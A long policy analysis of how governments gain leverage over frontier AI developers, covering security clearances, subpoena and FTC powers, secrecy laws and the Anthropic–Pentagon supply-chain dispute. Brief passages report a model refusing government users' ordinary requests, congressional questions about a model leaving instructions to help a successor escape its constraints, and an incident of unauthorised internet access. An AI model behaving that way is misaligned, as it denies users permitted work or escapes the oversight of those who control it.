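Equal access from the start would sometimes be more dangerous than giving defenders access first. Anthropic discovered that its model Claude Mythos could find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Breaking Defense reported that the company delayed the model's release and shared a preview with 150 organisations that work on cyber defence, hoping they could fix the vulnerabilities before criminals and foreign governments found them. If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers would have had it before the fixes were ready.

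Most of those 150 organisations could not protect a country on their own. Governments run some of the systems most worth attacking, and they can reach rural hospitals and small water companies unknown to AI developers. The order directs agencies to help such places get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The cryptography findings would also have been hard to handle without telling a government first.

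A developer may also benefit. Government testers have already found jailbreaks companies missed, and agencies with access to classified intelligence can look for dangers a company wouldn't think to test for. Ropes & Gray expects the clearinghouse to offer participants useful information about vulnerabilities. A company that takes part also has a say in choosing the trusted partners, which has commercial value because those partners get the best models before their competitors do.

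Ropes & Gray warns that early access could also expose a company's trade secrets during the 30 days, and that a court could later order the company to hand over vulnerability data it had shared. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects some of this sharing from liability, but it was due to lapse at the end of September and, as of mid-November, was due to expire in December.

The defensive argument justifies a head start long enough to find and fix problems. It doesn't justify hiding that head start from the public forever, or letting the agency that breaks foreign codes also use an unreleased model to look for new ways to break into systems. The order mentions limits on how the government may use a model, and publishing their general terms would reassure people without helping an attacker.

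### Why developers need security clearances

Some of what the government knows about a model is classified, and a company can read it only through people with a security clearance. In the United States, a person generally has to pass a background investigation, sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for their work to see classified information. A company that wants to store such information on its premises also needs a clearance for the site. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for this clearance, and the government checks whether foreign owners could influence the company.

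A frontier developer has at least two reasons to want cleared staff. Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign government is trying to steal the developer's model weights, but the details could reveal a source, so the agencies may share them only with people who hold clearances. The developer may also need clearances to learn how its model did on the classified benchmark, especially which tasks it succeeded at, because a score alone does little to help engineers fix problems.

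Clearance rules can prevent a company's staff from sharing what they know about a model with each other. If six employees have clearances and the best safety researcher doesn't, the six may know that the model can do something alarming but be unable to tell the person most likely to stop it. Executives without clearances have to trust a colleague's advice about a danger the colleague can't describe.

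Classification also prevents a disclosure law from making developers publish the results. The federal government decides what to declassify, and an employee who published a classified score would risk prosecution. A state legislature can't override those classification decisions. Congress could require summaries, but it would have to place that duty on the agencies because developers have no right to publish the results.

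A developer can usually still run its own tests and publish the results. The president's classification rules apply to information that the government owns, produces or controls, which normally excludes a company's independent measurement of its own model. Readers could then learn roughly what the NSA knows, though not the details of how it found out. A company that had seen the classified results would need to be careful, because officials might suspect that its own test drew on theirs.

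#### What happened to SentinelOne

The executive branch can withdraw the clearances it grants. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts have since been reluctant to question the reasons for revoking one. Officials normally have to give an employee reasons and a chance to appeal, but they can suspend access while they investigate.

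A clearance decision aimed at one person can also affect their employer. Chris Krebs led CISA during Trump's first term until Trump fired him for publicly defending the security of the 2020 election. On April 9, 2025, Trump signed a memorandum that revoked any clearance Krebs held and ordered an investigation into his time in government. The memorandum also suspended clearances held by people at organisations associated with Krebs, naming his employer, the American cybersecurity company SentinelOne, until officials had reviewed whether those clearances were in the national interest.

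The direct damage seems to have been small. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later, saying this was a fight he needed to take on outside the company. Reuters asked 33 of the largest American cybersecurity companies and three industry groups about Trump's action, and only one of the industry groups, the Cyber Threat Alliance, commented on it. Many of the companies sell to the government and had an obvious reason to keep quiet, although their silence isn't proof of fear, because companies often avoid political disputes.

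Informational leverage played no part in this dispute, which was about public statements from 2020. The government wasn't threatening to reveal anything about SentinelOne, and the president could have signed the same memorandum even if the company had published every document it owned. The government's power came from controlling who may read its secrets, and developers can't weaken that control by publishing their own information.

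A suspension would probably hurt a frontier developer more. It could cut the company off from its own classified test results, warnings about attempts to steal its models, and classified contracts. In the earlier example, a developer with no secrets left expected to lose 70 by refusing a demand and 80 by meeting it, so it refused. If refusing also put its clearances at risk, adding an expected loss of 15, it would expect to lose 85 by refusing and would yield.

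Courts offer some protection when the motive is plainly retaliation. In May 2025 a federal judge struck down an order against the law firm Perkins Coie that had, among other things, suspended its employees' clearances. In December 2025 another judge blocked the government from enforcing its revocation of the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, nine months after Trump had ordered it. The government has at most 30 days to review a new AI model, so a developer that lost its clearances during a review would probably have to decide whether to launch long before a judge ruled on the suspension.

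## Legal powers to demand information, punish misstatements and forbid publication

Governments can order companies to hand over documents, take them to court over false statements and, in a few fields, forbid them to publish what they know. A developer can do without security clearances, but these powers are compulsory. They account for C in the earlier formula, the expected legal cost of refusing a government's demand.

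Publication is more likely to raise C than to leave it unchanged, because a published report gives investigators leads and gives prosecutors statements to check against the facts. Supporters of publication might hope instead that C stays the same while the information term falls to zero. Publishing more doesn't weaken or strengthen powers to forbid publication, but those powers limit how much a disclosure law can make public.

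### Powers to demand information

Four powers matter most to the leading developers:

| Power | When the government can use it | Penalty for refusing | Court review | Are the answers confidential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | When it needs information to carry out the act, including for studies of American industry | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison for a wilful refusal | The government can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena, and the company can object there | Yes, if the company asks, unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence |
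| Congressional subpoena | When a committee is investigating something on which Congress could legislate | Contempt of Congress, with one to twelve months in jail | Usually only after the company has refused | Only if the committee chooses |
| Federal Trade Commission demand | When the agency has reason to believe a company holds material relevant to a possible unfair or deceptive practice | None until a court orders compliance, then contempt of court | The company can ask the agency to narrow the demand, then oppose it in court | Exempt from public records requests, but Congress and other law enforcers can obtain them |
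| EU AI Act | When the Commission needs information to assess whether a developer complies with the act | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine | Yes, with exceptions for sharing between authorities |

#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government demand reports and inspect records. This power is less well known than the president's power to make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026 (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

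President Biden used that section in an October 2023 executive order on AI. It required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training activities, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. The state laws later adopted the same threshold. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had begun compelling these reports, and in September the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make them quarterly. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, and the department never finished the rule.

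The reports went to one department in confidence. For about a year, then, federal law compelled developers to give the government exclusive access, the reverse of what supporters of publication want. If developers had already been publishing the same material, the order would have added little to what officials knew.

Critics objected that a law about wartime production was an odd basis for permanent reporting on AI. The objection has some merit, but the act applies broadly. Congress has repeatedly widened its definition of "national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, and each change has expanded the purposes for which a president can use the act.

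The act is also temporary. Most of it lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress then revived it through the annual defence bill of December 2025, which extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding bill moved the date to December 11, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). That bill became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The power to demand information is among the provisions that will expire. Congress could extend the act again in the new defence bill, an obvious place to do so, but that bill was still unfinished on November 30, according to Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026).

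A House bill, HR 7688, would extend the act to September 2031. The responsible committee approved it 41 to 0. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would let the president issue priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That limit applies to orders about contracts, not to demands for information. If the act survives, with or without these changes, a future president could require the 2023 reports again through another executive order.

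#### Congress

House Democrats sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, but they could not compel answers because members of the minority party cannot call a hearing or issue a subpoena (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Their two letters had 51 signatures between them (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). The letters set a deadline of August 24 and contained 23 numbered questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints.

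Democrats will soon hold majorities in both chambers of Congress. They won at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats in November, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm expects the new Congress to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas from January, and to ask developers how they test models before release, how they decide on the models' uses and how they monitor the models afterwards.

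A congressional committee needs a valid legislative purpose to issue a subpoena, which is easy to show for AI because Congress is considering several bills on it. A company that refuses a subpoena risks prosecution for contempt, although the Justice Department decides whether to bring the case and may not want to help a Congress run by the other party. The Senate can instead ask a court to order a private company to comply. The Constitution protects legislators from lawsuits over their official work, so a company generally can't sue a committee to stop a subpoena. To challenge one, it has to refuse to comply and then defend the refusal.

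Congress is freer than the other three to publish what it gets. The freedom of information law doesn't apply to it, nor does the federal statute that punishes officials for leaking trade secrets. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court accepted that a senator could not be prosecuted for reading the classified Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record.

A committee that publishes a developer's answers reduces the informational leverage of any agency that already had them, because the agency's access is no longer exclusive. But a committee chair can also gain leverage by threatening to publish the answers. The threat is more believable than an agency official's because the chair could lawfully carry it out. A developer that had already published the same facts would have nothing to fear from it, so a disclosure law would clearly help the company here.

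#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer-protection law. On October 14, 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each was more than 50 pages long and sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. The agency also planned to compel senior AI executives to testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News, whose article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the investigation had begun in the summer.

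OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could legally have refused, because nobody has to obey an FTC demand until a federal court enforces it, and courts sometimes decline to. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked a demand aimed at Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting on Elon Musk's social network. Courts uphold most demands, however. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency has needed to show little more than that it has authority to investigate, that its demand is reasonably specific and that the material is relevant.

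The FTC can also require companies to file special reports even when it doesn't suspect lawbreaking. It used this power in January 2024 to study investments in AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The law protects trade secrets in both kinds of answer, so a developer's replies can leave the FTC with private information about it long after the investigation ends.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC and helps lead the White House task force that told AI companies to report incidents immediately. A developer that is slow to cooperate with the task force may reasonably wonder whether the FTC will investigate it, and that concern can pressure it to cooperate even if the task force knows none of its secrets.

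#### The European Commission

The Commission's AI Office could not use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. *Article 91*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission request documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and request access through a programming interface or other means, including source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

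According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a developer can be fined for ignoring a request as well as for breaking the act's main rules. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, a 3 percent fine would be €600 million, far more than any penalty in the American state laws, and losing the European market could cost it even more.

The European Commission says its AI Office had already received information from developers and held technical discussions with them during the previous year. However, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With too few staff, the office has good reason to start with whatever developers have already published.

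#### From a public report to the next demand

OpenAI's August 26 report on the Hugging Face breach disclosed that one internal team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. An investigator who read this could ask for the team's messages from that week, the names of the managers it told, and any decision to keep the tests running. Without the report, the investigator would have had to ask for everything about network security since the spring and hope it included the right message.

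The FTC sent its demands seven weeks after the report. The demands are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much they drew on the report. Still, a precise question is harder for the company to evade and, under *Morton Salt*, harder to challenge.

Redactions can help investigators in the same way. California's SB 53 makes developers describe their redactions and keep the full text, so investigators can subpoena a particular redacted passage, and the company can't reply that it no longer exists. If a developer redacts heavily to protect its trade secrets, its descriptions will also show investigators where to find them.

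Publication can also reduce the number of demands. A committee that has read a full account may not bother with a subpoena, and a subpoena for published information threatens the company only with the expense of complying. The government is also supposed to use the Defense Production Act's information power only when no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. But the remaining demands will be about whatever the company left out, which is usually what it most wanted to keep private. For any developer with something embarrassing to hide, I expect the pressure from those demands to outweigh the benefit of receiving fewer of them.

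### Punishing false statements

A developer that says nothing about a risk is hard to prosecute for lying about it. A disclosure law requires the developer to make statements, and the state can check whether they are true.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also follow their own published frameworks and may not misstate whether they are doing so. The ban on false statements doesn't cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The act's penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that lies about catastrophic risk appears to face no fine under the act.

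The duty to follow the framework is the more unusual part. California mostly lets developers choose their own safety measures, but a large developer that publishes a promise to test every model for a certain danger is bound by it. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI relied on this kind of commitment.

#### Consumer-protection law

Federal and state consumer laws forbid deceptive business practices, whether or not a company is required to publish anything. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive.

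Privacy policies show how such a law combines with a duty to publish. California has required commercial websites that collect personal data to post a privacy policy since 2004. Companies decide most of what the policy promises, but regulators can then hold them to it. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled and accepted a long-lasting order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the agency accused it of violating that order. Facebook's published promises had given the government continuing supervision of the company that it would not otherwise have had.

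Regulators have already applied these laws to AI. In 2024 the FTC acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. Curi reported that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

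It is less clear that a safety framework misleads consumers, because few of them read one. A regulator would have an easier case if the company had repeated the framework's claims in its advertising or a business customer had relied on them when buying.

#### Securities law

Investors do read such documents, and securities law gives them stronger rights. A developer that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. If that document contains a materially false statement or misleads by omission, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care.

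A false statement in a safety report or blog post can also be securities fraud if investors would consider it important and the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. This applies even to companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange, such as Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for defrauding investors.

Much of what developers publish about catastrophic risk is opinion, which is harder to prove false than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. A developer that wrote "We believe the risk is low" could therefore be in legal trouble if its own staff had reached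 a different conclusion in an internal report. If a court orders the company to produce both the public and private versions of a risk assessment, outsiders can see how they differ and use the difference as evidence.

#### What each sentence costs

Suppose a developer publishes 200 factual statements a year about its models and safeguards, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of being materially false. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Most of these errors would be honest, and SB 53's good-faith exception would protect the company from that act's penalties. The exception doesn't cover actions by the FTC or lawsuits by buyers of newly issued shares, and proving good faith may cost a company more than the fine would have.

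The law firm WilmerHale already advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A cautious developer will also write statements that are hard to prove false, such as "We take the security of our models seriously", but readers learn nothing from them. Legislators can counter this by requiring specific facts, such as test scores and dates, but a more precise duty also gives the state more to enforce.

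Confidential reports carry some of the same liability, since lying to a federal agency is a crime and SB 53's wording isn't limited to public statements. But a false statement may go unnoticed for years in a report that only a state emergency office receives. Publishing the report lets employees, competitors and groups like the Midas Project spot the error and tell the attorney general, who still decides which tips to pursue.

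#### Is open enforcement better than private pressure?

Supporters of publication can accept all this and still argue that the developer is better off than under confidential reporting. An attorney general who sues has to persuade a judge that a specific statement was false, and the company can answer in public and appeal. An official who hints in a meeting that a confidential report might reach the legislature doesn't have to prove anything, and the company can't complain without revealing the report.

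This is a good reply, and publication strengthens it in one respect. If all the leading developers have published similar admissions and the state sues only the one that criticised the governor, anyone can see the difference in treatment. Courts are reluctant to dismiss a case on the ground that the government chose its target unfairly, and they want evidence that it left similar companies alone. Public reports could supply that evidence, whereas if the reports were confidential, no developer would know what the others had admitted.

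The reply works best for cases that reach a judge, and many don't. A company under investigation may have to produce millions of documents, prepare its executives to testify and explain the matter to investors before anyone has accused it of anything. Many would rather settle. An official who can open an investigation, or leave one unresolved, therefore still has something to bargain with, and a developer's public statements make it easier to find a respectable reason for opening one.

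The exchange still seems worthwhile for honest developers, because they give up a secret that officials could exploit and take on a legal risk that they can reduce by being accurate. There is little reason to regret that a developer that has been misleading people would lose its secret and be exposed to that legal risk.

### Forbidding publication

The United States can also order people not to publish what they have discovered. The two laws that most directly allow this were not written with AI in mind.

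#### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office lets defence and other agencies examine patent applications that might affect national security. If the head of an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the office must issue a secrecy order. According to the Federal Register (2025), the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent while the order lasts. Each order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it for as long as the agency says the national interest requires. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation.

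At the end of September 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's figures. The office had imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before and eight times as many as in 2020. The Navy and Air Force requested most of them, and the NSA requested two. None applied to private inventors without government funding. *Your patent sucks*, a talk transcript, reports a later total of 6,543 and 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025.

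These figures aren't broken down by technology, so the public can't tell whether any of the orders cover AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government also hadn't released the criteria agencies use. The organisation suggested that orders on private inventors might be unconstitutional restraints on speech, but nobody seemed to have tested this in court as of its 2013 count (Federation of American Scientists, 2013).

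The most relevant precedent comes from cryptography. In 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and on a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler. Both complained publicly, and the government withdrew the orders within months. Publicity worked because the inventors were willing to talk about the orders, and a frontier developer with large federal contracts might be less willing.

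The act has a large gap for AI because it applies only to inventions that someone tries to patent. Developers rarely need to patent a training method that they can keep as a trade secret, and they do not patent test scores or incident reports. Secrecy orders could therefore stop a developer from publishing some technical methods, but they would apply to hardly any of the information that disclosure laws cover.

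#### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act applies much more broadly. It treats all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as "restricted data" unless the government has released it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is restricted no matter who wrote it, even if no official has stamped the document. A physicist who works out a weapon design at home, without seeing a government file, has in principle created restricted data.

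The government used this power against a magazine in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had pieced together from public sources and interviews how a hydrogen bomb works, and *The Progressive* planned to publish his article. In March a federal judge in Wisconsin forbade publication, accepting that the article might help another country build a bomb sooner even though much of the material was already available. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur researcher containing similar information. The government dropped its case in September, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

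No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The Supreme Court had set a very demanding standard for banning publication in the Pentagon Papers case eight years earlier, and the Wisconsin judge thought that information about hydrogen bombs met it. The episode is weak evidence for either side. It shows that a judge will sometimes ban publication, but that the ban may last only until someone else works out the same information.

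The act already applies to AI in one narrow sense, because a model that produced a real weapon design would be producing restricted data. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models for this danger, and the two later built a filter for nuclear questions. This work requires government specialists because the company's own staff generally can't know which answers are correct. No court appears to have used the act to bar a developer from publishing information about a model. Congress has not passed a born-secret law for AI, or for the biological and cyber information that models may also contain.

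#### Deciding how far a disclosure duty reaches

California's SB 53 lets developers redact whatever they must to comply with other laws. If Congress declared certain results of AI hacking tests restricted from the moment a developer obtained them, SB 53 would require less disclosure without being amended. A state also can't make a company publish what federal law forbids. Even a federal disclosure law would be limited by other laws that require secrecy.

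A government with such a power would decide which facts it alone could hold, and in the formula, x would stay close to 1 for those facts. Officials would also gain leverage over developers that want to publish. A company hoping to announce a scientific breakthrough before a share sale, or to answer a critic with its test results, would need permission, and the official who could grant it might want something in return. Under the patent law, officials decide each year whether to renew the order.

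The rule the NSA is reportedly considering for AI code-breaking results would be a step in this direction. The government could make such a rule easier to check by publishing how many AI findings it restricts each year and the broad field of each. The patent office has published totals for its own restrictions for decades without revealing an invention.

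## Government purchasing power and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Governments buy AI as well as regulating it, and a large customer can ask for a great deal without using any compulsory power. Procurement leverage, P in the earlier formula, is the pressure a government applies by granting, withholding or conditioning contracts. It takes three main forms:

- The government can award a contract to a developer, or end one.
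- It can buy only on certain terms, for instance about what its staff may use a model for.
- It can exclude a developer from the work other companies do for the government, so that a firm writing software for the army may not build the developer's model into it.

Officials don't need secret information to use their purchasing power against a developer. For example, a defence ministry can drop a supplier because of something the supplier's chief executive said on television.

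The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon involved all three forms. Two courts have examined it, so much of what the two sides said to each other in private is now public.

### How a contract clause led to a ban

Judge Rita Lin recounts most of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company's site a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

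Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would pick targets and attack them by itself.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any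 lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other agencies. Hegseth might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential to the military.

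Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic itself was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

On March 3, Hegseth formalized the designation under both the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and a 2010 provision on military information systems. The next day, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

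On March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts, because Congress sends challenges under the 2018 act directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the 2010 law. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict.

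### Two courts, two answers

| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and the designation under the 2010 law | The designation under the 2018 act |
| Does the law cover Anthropic's conduct? | No. It concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system | Yes, by two votes to one. It concerns the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product so as to deny or disrupt its use |
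| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No. It acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No. Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes. Anthropic received prompt notice and could respond afterwards |
| Result | The orders and the designation are unlawful | The designation stands |

The two results can coexist because the laws are worded differently. The 2010 law refers to an adversary and the 2018 act to any person, so the 2018 act is easier to apply to an American company that openly disagrees with its customer. The courts' views on retaliation are much harder to reconcile.

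#### Lin's reasons

Lin accepted that Anthropic's public comments on military AI were protected speech. The government therefore had to show that it would have taken the same measures without those comments, and Lin found that it had not shown this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while agencies praised its work. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers.

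The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Pentagon rules assign such assessments to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company was engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". His main technical claim was that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change it during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

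By the end, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. It also conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors. Anthropic lost on one point, because Lin did not accept that Trump had clearly exceeded the president's powers.

#### The majority and the dissent in Washington

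Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They found ample support for the Pentagon's view that Claude might not perform as needed. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also recently disagreed over whether their contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation.

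Lin had given such incidents little weight. In one, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In the overseas operation, an unnamed Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned how the military was using Claude, but there was no evidence that the company tried to stop it. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection.

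The majority also read the 2018 act broadly. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something. No bad motive was required, because what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

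On free speech, Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and that the Pentagon had kept giving it work. In the passage Reason reproduces, he noted that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations broke down.

Both judges rely on events from the same few days in February. Lin emphasises that the punishment came a day after Amodei publicly criticised the Pentagon's position, while Katsas emphasises that the same statement was Anthropic's final refusal. The dates don't show whether the criticism or the refusal caused the ban, because Amodei's statement contained both. The wording of Michael's memo and the friendly email of March 4 seem to favour Lin's reading. However, Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's much broader orders, which are easier to see as punishment than a decision about the Pentagon's own suppliers is.

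Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, dissented (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, reported the remark). She argued that Congress wrote the 2018 act to stop deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and that Anthropic had deceived nobody. Because she thought the act did not apply, she did not address the question of speech. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

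Henderson's warning about the consequences of the majority's reading matters most for leverage. Under that reading, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The Pentagon could then threaten to exclude contractors that reject its preferred terms of use. The ruling could apply to many of the safety restrictions that developers place on their models, though presumably not to disagreements about price, which have nothing to do with how a product functions.

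#### Appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

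In California, the government appealed the March injunction, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the Washington case as ongoing in mid-November.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

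The $200 million agreement was a small part of the revenue Anthropic could lose. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the agreement's maximum value. Most of the threat therefore came from the third form of procurement leverage, exclusion from other companies' work.

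Lin blocked most of the measures after they had been in force for only a month. In that time, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no military role. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

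The effect since then is harder to measure. The government cited news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, but Lin thought this was weak evidence because the injunction was already protecting the company. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation before a planned share sale. Anthropic has an interest in a high figure. But the injunction never covered the designation under the 2018 act, so some of the damage could have continued.

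The designation may also affect more business than it legally covers. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the California court that, under the designation based on the 2010 law, contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing military software. After the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor might well stop, since replacing one AI model costs much less than losing a military contract.

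### Did the pressure depend on secrets?

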